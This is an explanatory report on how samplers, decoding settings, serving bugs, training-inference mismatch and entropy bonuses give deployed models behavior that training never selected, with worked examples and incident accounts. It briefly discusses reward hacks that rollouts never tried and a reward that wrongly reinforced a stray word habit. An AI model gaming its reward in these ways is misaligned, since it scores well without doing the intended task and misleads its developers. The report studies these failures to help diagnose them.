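# Behavior That Training Never Selected: Exploration Noise, Sampling and Decoding in Deployed Models

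## What training shapes and what the sampler adds

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate rule picks one token. Many agents that play games or control machines work the same way, with actions in place of tokens. The probabilities that a model gives to each possible token or action in a given situation are its *policy*. The rule that picks one is the *sampler*, also called the decoding rule when the output is text. Users interact with the *deployed policy*, which combines the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the sampler and the serving software.

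Training shapes a model's weights, but engineers usually set the sampler by hand, and serving software can have bugs. A deployed model can therefore show *unselected behavior*, which is behavior whose frequency can't be explained by rewards or training data that favored it. It might be an unrelated word in the middle of a sensible answer, or a pointless move by a game-playing agent. Anyone fixing it needs to know whether it came from the weights, the sampler or the serving software, since retraining is an expensive way to correct a sampler setting.

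Some researchers already make this distinction when they measure models. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) judges a model by the distribution of responses that its decoding protocol produces, "including temperature and any truncation". An explainer from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, likewise treats the choice of sampling rule as part of the system around the neural network, and notes that any such choice can make a model more predictable, creative or cautious.

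### From scores to a token

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the *softmax*. If s(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

q(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 4.50, 2.20 and 0. Their exponentials are about 90, 9 and 1, which add up to 100, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

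*Temperature*, written T, divides every score before the exponential:

q_T(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T).

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Values above 1 flatten it, and as T grows without limit it approaches equal probability for every token. Values below 1 sharpen it. *Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the highest score, argmax s(v), and is the limit as T falls to 0. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the software needs a rule to choose between them.

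Temperature alone never removes a token. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, even the least likely one keeps a strictly positive probability, which is why engineers nearly always combine temperature with *truncation*. Truncation picks an allowed set S of tokens, gives everything outside it a probability of exactly zero, and rescales the rest:

q'(v) = q_T(v) / Σ q_T(u) for v in S, with the sum over S only.

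In *top-k* sampling, S contains the k most likely tokens. In *top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, the software adds tokens to S, from most to least likely, until their probabilities add up to at least p, which is commonly 0.9 to 0.95.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
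| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 makes the rarest token about four times as common, and lowering T from 1 to 0.5 makes that token about eighty times rarer.

The order of the steps matters too, so two programs with the same temperature and top-p settings can behave quite differently. For example, with T = 1.5 and a top-p threshold of 0.85, *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) applies temperature first, which lowers token A's probability to 0.79. The set then has to include B as well, and B comes up about 18 percent of the time. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) defines the set from the model's own probabilities and applies temperature inside it. A's original probability of 0.90 already exceeds the threshold, so the set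 contains only A and B never appears.

Truncation also has drawbacks. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that a fixed k lets gibberish through when the model is nearly certain and removes good options when many words would do. Top-p adapts to the situation but can remove too much. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a document that begins with "Donald". GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other continuation, including those that the training text supported.

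### What each kind of training scores

Most of a language model's training is next-token prediction on text that people wrote. The loss for each position is −log q(v), where q(v) is the probability the model gave to v, the token that came next. In CSET's illustration, a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the" gets a high loss, and the update makes "be" more likely. In the three-token example, the loss is about 0.1 if A comes next and 4.6 if C does. Supervised fine-tuning, a later stage, usually applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples. The sampler plays no part in the calculation, because the model is assigning probabilities to existing text rather than generating its own.

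Reinforcement learning scores the model's own output. A *rollout* is one complete run of the model, drawn during training so that it can be scored, and drawing one requires a sampler. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents the procedure for a model called R1-Zero. For each question the system drew 16 answers at T = 1. Simple rules then checked whether the final answer was right and whether the format was correct. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of its group,

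A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Each step covered 32 questions, hence 512 answers, and training ran for 10,400 steps, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers in all.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers cover a tiny part of what the model could have written. The exponential of a finite score is always above zero, so Wu and colleagues conclude that, unless the software masks some tokens, every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite answer the generation rules allow. If a behavior has probability s per rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. A behavior with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 530 times among the 5.3 million answers. At one in 100 million, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of appearing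 at all. These estimates treat s as fixed, but it changes as training updates the policy. The prompts matter as much as the number of draws. R1-Zero's questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, so a habit that only a conversation about illness would bring out had little chance of being rewarded.

If training never sampled an act, we can conclude only that no reward depended on it. The act's probability may still have changed. Probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers that of others, and a weight update for one situation also changes behavior in similar ones.

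### Where the tail comes from

Hewitt and colleagues trace the leftover probability to the loss itself. As q(v) approaches zero, −log q(v) goes to infinity, so a model that rules out a word and then meets it in the text pays an unbounded penalty. The cheap insurance is to leave a little probability on everything. They describe the result as a mixture,

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × something close to uniform,

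with λ near 1, and they interpret truncation as an attempt to strip out the near-uniform part. The mixture is an idealization, as they acknowledge. They also show what the near-uniform part can do, using a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it. Once smoothing lets through a single word that the original model ruled out, the next prediction starts from a history that never occurred in training, and the text collapses into nonsense.

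The architecture also contributes. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) notes that the last layer of a language model expands a limited internal representation into scores for a far larger vocabulary. The layer therefore cannot reproduce every pattern of probabilities, and some error always remains. On both accounts, the tail contains probability that the training text does not support, mixed with rare words that it does. Ji and colleagues show that a different formula, sparsemax, which replaces the entropy term behind softmax with a quadratic one, assigns exactly zero to low-scoring tokens.

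### What "selected" means

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris define selection in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern is selected when it comes to affect the probabilities of actions more strongly and in more contexts. Reinforcement learning selects patterns by strengthening those behind highly rewarded actions. For example, if grabbing trash earns reward whenever trash is near, training strengthens the circuits that make the model more likely to grab it.

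Their model combines selection pressure with what they call implicit priors, meaning whatever else makes a pattern likely, such as habits left over from pretraining or a bias toward simple solutions. They compare the combination to Bayesian updating, where the result depends on the starting point as well as the evidence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one such starting point. In its account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant.

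Mallen and Shlegeris also think that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the intended task) that the reward would have favored, because no rollout tried them. The training sampler therefore limits which behaviors selection can act on.

Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt on a hard graph-coloring task from 12 to 96 percent, but with 2,048 attempts per problem, the model reached 100 percent both before and after training. Across all their tests, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, lost much less of what they could solve before training. These results support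 the view that reward mostly shifts probability among behaviors already within the starting model's reach, though the evidence comes from fairly small models on tasks with checkable answers.

The follow-up paper, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names several limits of the selection model. The selection model leaves out an AI model's own reflection and anything resembling cultural evolution among AI systems. Different motivations can also produce the same behavior in training but different behavior in deployment. A simpler limit for this report is that the selection model doesn't cover temperature, which is a sampler setting and not a pattern inside the network. The selection model predicts what the weights will favor, so the sampler's contribution has to be added separately.

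### Three routes for noise to reach users

It is tempting to say of any random-looking behavior that no optimizer selected it. Whether that is true depends on when the noise entered.

Some sampling noise was already present when training scored outcomes. R1-Zero's rollouts at T = 1 included many low-probability tokens, and the reward applied to whatever followed from them. Training made common slips less likely if they ruined answers, and any that remained had been tested millions of times. Here "no optimizer selected it" holds only for acts too rare to have been sampled. Language mixing is harder to classify. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and its reward took no account of language. DeepSeek suggests that the cause may be pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages. But reinforcement learning clearly affected the habit. In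 a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency got steadily worse as reinforcement learning went on, and adding a reward for consistency stopped the decline but slightly reduced coding performance.

Some training objectives include an *entropy bonus*, a term that favors spreading the policy's probability across more actions, even when the task reward does not. The phrase "behavior that training never selected" is then only partly right, because training selected the spread but not the particular acts it makes possible. Next-token loss has a similar effect when it leads a model to keep some probability on every word as a hedge against being wrong.

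**Noise or distortion added afterwards.** An operator might add randomness whose effects training never scored, by raising the temperature or leaving on a training technique such as epsilon-greedy, which replaces a small fraction of an agent's actions with random ones. Faulty serving software can also distort output. InfoQ (2025) reported three overlapping faults in August and September 2025 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted token generation for three models over several days. A compiler bug broke an approximate top-k operation and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It is strictly true that training never selected any of this output, because no reward or training text had favored it.

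Changes made after training can also be deliberate and useful. According to *Light-R1* (2025), developers commonly deploy long-reasoning models at T = 0.6, following DeepSeek, although R1-Zero's rollouts used T = 1. In the three-token example, that change would reduce token C from one draw in 100 to about one in 1,850. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the same model, trained further at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, scored 64.6, 67.6 and 65.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training worked best at 0.85, but the developers kept 0.6 for inference because it gave better average results there.

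The word "unselected" doesn't fit that choice neatly, because people picked 0.6 by looking at benchmark scores, and Mallen and Shlegeris count developers' own testing as a form of selection. Ji and colleagues go further and argue that every standard decoder is itself an optimizer. Softmax sampling at temperature T, for instance, exactly maximizes the expected score plus T times the entropy. This is mathematically correct, but that quantity includes only the model's scores and a preference for spread, not whether the answer turns out well. A decoder can therefore be optimal in this sense and still produce behavior that no reward or data favored. If developers train the sampler itself, however, its noise can become part of what training selects. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes learning the temperature from the task reward, jointly with the choice of tokens, and noise set that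 way belongs with the noise that training scored.

### Odd behavior that training did reinforce

Strange output can also come from training that successfully taught the wrong goal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear recent case, in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The behavior looked like a glitch, and any single use of the word could easily have been mistaken for a chance result of sampling.

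The goblin mentions were concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions, nearly eighty times the rate in other responses. When OpenAI's staff compared training rollouts with and without the creature words, they found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, where the reward had never applied, and some of the rollouts containing it went back into later training data. Someone who examined only ordinary conversations would have found no reward for goblins and might have wrongly concluded that training had not selected for them.

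To fix this, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the source, so the company added an instruction in its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention goblins.

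## Recording how outputs are drawn in training and in deployment

An investigation of odd behavior can start with a side-by-side record of the sampler used for training rollouts and the one used in deployment. Where they differ, users may see behavior that was never scored in training.

The example below is for an imagined team that trains Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The team copies its rollout settings from *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026), which used them on smaller Qwen3 models. For deployment, it keeps Alibaba's suggested temperature and truncation, as listed in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). The FP8 and hardware entries are hypothetical.

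| Setting | Training rollouts | Deployment | Who sets it in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 0.7 | Developer's default, unless the operator or user overrides it |
| Truncation | None | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | Developer's default, unless the operator or user overrides it |
| Numerical precision | BF16 | FP8 | Operator |
| Batch size | 512 responses per training step | Changes from moment to moment | Operator's limits and other users' traffic |
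| Software | vLLM to sample, FSDP2 to train | vLLM | Operator |
| Hardware | One type of GPU | Two types of GPU | Operator or cloud provider |

BF16 and FP8 are number formats that use 16 and 8 bits. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory but rounds them more coarsely. vLLM is a program for generating text from a model, and FSDP2 is a library for training one.

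Some rows need more than one entry, because a program can multiply at one precision and add up the results at another. The precision can also depend on the hardware. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, some GPUs, especially newer ones, round intermediate sums that older ones keep at higher precision. Moving a model to new machines can therefore change the numbers it computes even if no setting changes.

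Li, Zhou and Lan point to two more items for the training column. If the sampler passes the trainer plain text instead of token IDs, the trainer may split the text into different tokens from the ones the sampler generated. If the training system drops some responses because of their reward, or postpones long ones, the remaining batch no longer represents what the sampler produced.

### What published defaults do to rare tokens

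Many open models come with a configuration file of suggested sampling settings. The table applies three of these to the three-token example from the previous section, in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Its values are for software that applies temperature before truncation.

| Settings | T | top-k | top-p | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts without truncation | 1 | none | none | 9% | 1% |
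| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 0.7 | 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 0.6 | 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 1.1 | none | 0.95 | 11% | 0 |

Both Qwen settings leave only token A. For the Thinking model, this depends on the order of the steps. If the software picked the allowed set from the original probabilities, B would remain and be drawn about 2 percent of the time. The Seed-OSS settings remove C but make B more common than at T = 1.

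If Seed-OSS's developer also sampled the training rollouts at a temperature of 1.1, the temperature row would show no change between training and deployment. The configuration file covers only deployment, so the values in the training column have to come from a technical report, the training code or the developer.

### Who controls the sampler

Whoever runs the server for an open model ultimately decides its sampling settings. When a model is offered through a company's API (the interface through which other programs send it requests), the provider decides which settings customers may change, and Anthropic has gradually withdrawn these options. AWS's documentation for older Claude models says customers can set top-p and top-k, with top-p at 0.999 and top-k off by default. For Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both.

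Starting with Opus 4.7, Claude models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's documentation, which recommends using prompts to steer the model instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three. For these models, an outside investigator can only write "set by the provider" and the date in those rows.

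Customers can still choose an effort level, which controls how much the model thinks and should have its own row. The default is medium on Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2, so a developer who switches between them without specifying a level changes the effort setting too, without seeing an error message.

The setting in a request may also differ from the one the server applies. Anthropic's API rejects a custom temperature for Sonnet 5, but OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, ignores it. A customer there could set T = 0, see no error and get the default. Sometimes the software sends a temperature that the user didn't choose. In the Cursor forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor staff confirmed that their coding tool was still sending a temperature that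 Opus 4.7 no longer accepted.

A missing setting can also affect safety tests. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to grade other models' answers. The tool didn't specify a temperature for the grader, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. As a result, some borderline answers passed in some runs and failed in others, with disagreement of up to about 50 percent over 20 identical runs. The record should therefore cover every model in the pipeline, including graders. Otherwise, an apparent change in the tested model's behavior might only be noise in the grading.

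### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

On a shared server, the same prompt often gets different answers at temperature 0, even though decoding is then greedy and involves no random choice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, explains why.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. When Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, he got 102 different totals.

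The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Servers group requests into batches to use their chips efficiently. A large batch has enough work for each GPU core to compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order. Matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, which make up much of a language model's computation, all contain sums like this.

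Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A user who sends the same prompt twice can't see or control that traffic, and the model's scores may differ slightly each time. This usually doesn't matter, but if the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers diverge.

He found that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is mostly not the cause in language models. He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. The usual computation for generating text avoids operations whose result depends on which core finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. Batch effects also occur on other kinds of chip.

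To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

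He then replaced the relevant code with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made generation slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix.

The fix makes answers repeatable but not more accurate, since rounding can still decide a near-tie, though now the same way each time. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling probably adds far more variation than batch size does, so batch effects should barely change how often a behavior occurs. They matter more to someone trying to reproduce one particular bad answer. Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the sampler's random choices) doesn't fully solve that problem, because the probabilities themselves can shift. Google Cloud's *Content generation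 parameters* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response when the seed is the same.

Anthropic's documentation likewise notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. When Tamba tested graders with the sampler forced to take the top token, one or two of seven borderline items still changed between passing and failing.

### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

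Rounding also affects training. Reinforcement learning systems for language models usually run the same weights in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts quickly, and a separate trainer computes the weight updates. The two programs do their arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This gap is called *training-inference mismatch*.

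Most of these differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition problem. The inference engine, using greedy decoding, produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights and the same preceding text, the trainer's most probable continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break, at about 56 percent.

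The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice of experts is all-or-nothing. A small rounding difference can therefore send a token to different experts in the two programs, and the effects spread through all later layers.

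There is a second source of mismatch. To save time, many systems let the sampler go on using old weights while the trainer updates its own copy. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources exactly. Let q(v) be the probability that the sampler gave to the token v it drew, p_new(v) the trainer's probability with its current weights, and p_old(v) the trainer's probability with the sampler's older weights. Then

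log p_new(v) − log q(v) = [log p_new(v) − log p_old(v)] + [log p_old(v) − log q(v)].

The first bracket is the *policy lag*, which comes only from the change in weights. The second is the *numerical discrepancy*, which comes only from the difference in software and precision. For example, if q is 0.50, p_old is 0.49 and p_new is 0.60, the total error is 0.182, with the lag contributing 0.202 and the discrepancy −0.020. To get p_old, the trainer must process the rollouts one extra time with the old weights.

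Both kinds of error can change a model in ways that its reward doesn't favor. Suppose every possible next token leads to the same reward. If the model samples from its own probabilities, the updates for the different tokens cancel out on average. If the tokens come from a slightly different distribution, the updates no longer cancel, and the weights drift.

Li, Zhou and Lan compared ways of correcting for this. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on number puzzles for 40 steps. One sampler used up-to-date weights in FP8, and another used BF16 but kept its original weights throughout. *Importance sampling* multiplies each token's update by p_new/q, capped at 2. *Score centering* removes the drift by subtracting the average update that the sampler's own distribution would produce. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles after training.

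| Correction | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model scored 8.2 percent before training and 46.5 percent after training with a matched sampler. Score centering was enough to undo the damage from quantization, but no correction fully made up for old weights.

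The quantized sampler's error and policy lag develop differently. The sampler's discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training, or about a 2 percent difference in probability. Policy lag grew a hundredfold, because each biased update moved the trainer further from the sampler and made the next update more biased. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose a method that treats the two errors separately and copies the new weights to the sampler when the lag gets too large. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a stale sampler, the method reached 51.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for matched training and 0.5 percent for importance sampling alone.

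Without the copying step, two of the three runs on the larger model finished less accurate than before training. The usual measure of divergence, computed on text from the old sampler, showed nothing wrong. The trained model had shifted toward tokens that the original model gave a probability below one in 1,000, and the old sampler rarely drew them. These tokens accounted for about 90 percent of the divergence in the trained model's own responses. A habit can therefore grow during training without appearing in the rollouts meant to reveal it, and catching it requires sampling from the current weights.

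Even small numerical discrepancies can do harm. Li, Zhou and Lan could have missed this, because forty steps is a short run and they treat ordinary BF16 sampling as their matched baseline. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared that kind of sampling, over hundreds of steps, with an engine called VeXact whose probabilities are identical to the trainer's. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training with vLLM began to fail after step 280, and the model's score on a mathematics test eventually fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact the model kept improving and reached 0.534. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse on another model, and prevented it either by importance sampling or by making the sampling and training programs match exactly.

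The VeXact experiments also measured whether updates changed token probabilities in the direction that matched the reward. During the first ten steps of training a small model with vLLM, 17.3 percent of the changes went in the wrong direction, compared with none with VeXact. Mismatch can therefore make a poorly rewarded token more likely, which is one way training itself can produce unselected behavior.

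Rounding noise is sometimes wanted. Li, Zhou and Lan mention a method, QeRL, that uses the noise of a quantized sampler to make the model try more varied answers. The reward then scores those answers, just as it scores answers produced by any other sampling noise in rollouts.

### Truncation during training

Truncation can hide a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. If the rollouts in the three-token example use top-p at 0.8, the sampler picks token A every time, because A's probability of 0.90 exceeds the threshold. A's true sampling probability is therefore 1, but some software reports the probability from before truncation, 0.90, which is also what the trainer computes. The matching values hide an error of log 0.90, or about −0.105, which is roughly five times the typical error from the FP8 sampler.

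Li, Zhou and Lan propose that the sampler report the probabilities it actually drew from. This makes the error visible and lets importance sampling correct for it in the tokens that appear. Importance sampling can't help with tokens outside the allowed set, because the sampler never draws them and there is nothing to reweight.

Another remedy is to keep the *sampling mask*, a list of the tokens that truncation allowed at each step. The trainer then applies the same mask and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to 1. With top-k at 2, for instance, the sampler draws A and B with probabilities of 0.909 and 0.091. The trainer's unmasked probabilities are 0.90 and 0.09, but they match the sampler's once the trainer also excludes C and rescales.

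In training without truncation, rewarding A lowers the probability of C. The mask removes C from the formula, so the update doesn't directly change C's score. If an operator later turns truncation off, C can appear again, with a probability that reinforcement learning never directly adjusted. A model trained with a mask therefore needs a record of the mask and a test before anyone loosens the truncation.

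### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Two of the three faults at Anthropic mentioned in the previous section disrupted token selection. In one, misconfigured servers put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers to some people who had written in English. InfoQ dates this fault to August 25 to 28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The other fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the incidents, the model computed its probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) set some steps to run in a 32-bit format. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes didn't, and that token could be dropped from consideration. Engineers had added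 a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding.

That bug was in an approximate version of top-k, which finds the most likely tokens faster than an exact search. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), says the problem affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. A later update added Opus 3 to the affected models.

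Anthropic's checks before release, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on small groups of servers, didn't reveal the faults. In a passage quoted in *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025), the company says this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss a stray character earlier in the output. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made bad examples hard to find. Counting characters from unexpected writing systems would have tested for the first fault more directly.

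To fix the top-k problem, Anthropic switched to an exact search and moved some additional operations to 32-bit precision. Exact search reduced efficiency much less than it once had, and the company accepted the small loss.

A record that listed only "top-k" and its value would have been the same before and after this fix. The record would also need to include whether the search was exact or approximate, which compiler version the servers used, and which workarounds were in place. Because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips), each kind needs its own deployment column.

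## Checking what an entropy bonus leaves in the policy

An entropy bonus acts on the weights, so its effects can reach users even when the sampler and software are the same in training and deployment. *Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and highest if every action is equally likely. Developers usually reward it so that an agent keeps trying alternatives instead of settling on the first thing that works.

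### The maximum-entropy objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected total reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for action a_t in state s_t, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The coefficient α (alpha) sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC), which developers use mostly for robots and other continuous control problems.

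The solution can be found one state at a time. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, meaning its immediate reward plus everything the agent expects to collect later, including later entropy bonuses. The policy at that state has to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a), subject to Σ π(a) = 1.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so Q(a) − α log π(a) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

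π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/α).

This is the softmax formula again, with values in place of scores and α in place of temperature. An operator can lower the temperature after training, but α has already shaped the weights. Substituting the solution back into the objective gives α log Z, the *soft value* of the state.

The formula determines how often the agent takes an action it has correctly learned is worse. The table assumes the best action is worth 1 more than each of the others.

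| α | One worse action | 99 worse actions, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

These rates are the optimum, so only a smaller α or a larger difference in reward will reduce them, not longer training. The right-hand column shows that many bad options can together have a high probability even when each one is rare. This matters for language models because their vocabularies are huge.

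### When the bonus changes which action looks best

So far the entropy bonus has only added noise around the right choice. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small problem in which the bonus makes the policy favor a different choice.

The agent twice picks a number between −1 and 1. On the first pick, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad state. In the good state, a number from −0.1 to 0.1 earns +1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that maximized only reward would go to the good state and pick a number near 0, for a return of about +1.

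With α = 1 and continuous actions, Z becomes an integral, which here is just the width of each range times the exponential of its reward:

V(good) = ln(0.2e + 1.8e^−20) ≈ −0.61

V(bad) = ln(2/e) ≈ −0.31

The bad state has the higher soft value. The paper's appendix gives −0.603 and −0.304, which are the same values multiplied by the discount factor of 0.99.

A uniform choice over a range of width w has entropy ln w, so the good state is worth 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.61 and the bad state is worth −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.31. The good state requires precision, which lowers its entropy by 2.30 relative to the bad state, and at this α that loss outweighs its reward advantage of 2.

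For the first pick, the formula sends the agent to the bad state about 57 percent of the time. The agent has learned the task, since in the good state it would miss the target less than once in 100 million tries. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the problem, its policy was a bell curve centered in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, a common algorithm they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

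An operator who deploys only the mean or the most probable action removes the noise but keeps this bias. Doing so makes the result worse in the toy problem, where the exact maximum-entropy policy averages about −0.15 when sampled and its greedy version gets −1 every time.

Lowering α below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87, solves this particular problem, because the agent then prefers the good state again. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no positive α is safe for every task. At α = 0.2, for example, the agent would still prefer the bad state if its reward were +0.6 instead of −1. Whether a given α is small enough therefore depends on the differences in reward that matter in the task.

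Their main theorem generalizes the trap. In any task with continuous actions, one can insert an extra step between any chosen state and each of its possible next states. In each extra step, one range of actions continues as before and another ends the task. Adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward for ending can give each extra step any soft value, and so make the maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state follow any distribution. The best policy for ordinary reward stays the same. Modifying every state this way can make the maximum-entropy policy earn as little as the worst policy in the original task.

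The theorem describes the policy after training has fully converged, so more data or exploration wouldn't help. It shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and a walking robot

To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO in three simulations, using five random seeds. The simulations were of a vehicle following a curved track at speed, a quadrotor (four-rotor drone) following a path, and a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC did worse than PPO in all three. SAC learned well when it controlled only the thrust and pitch of a simplified quadrotor. When it had to set the speed of all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO could still succeed.

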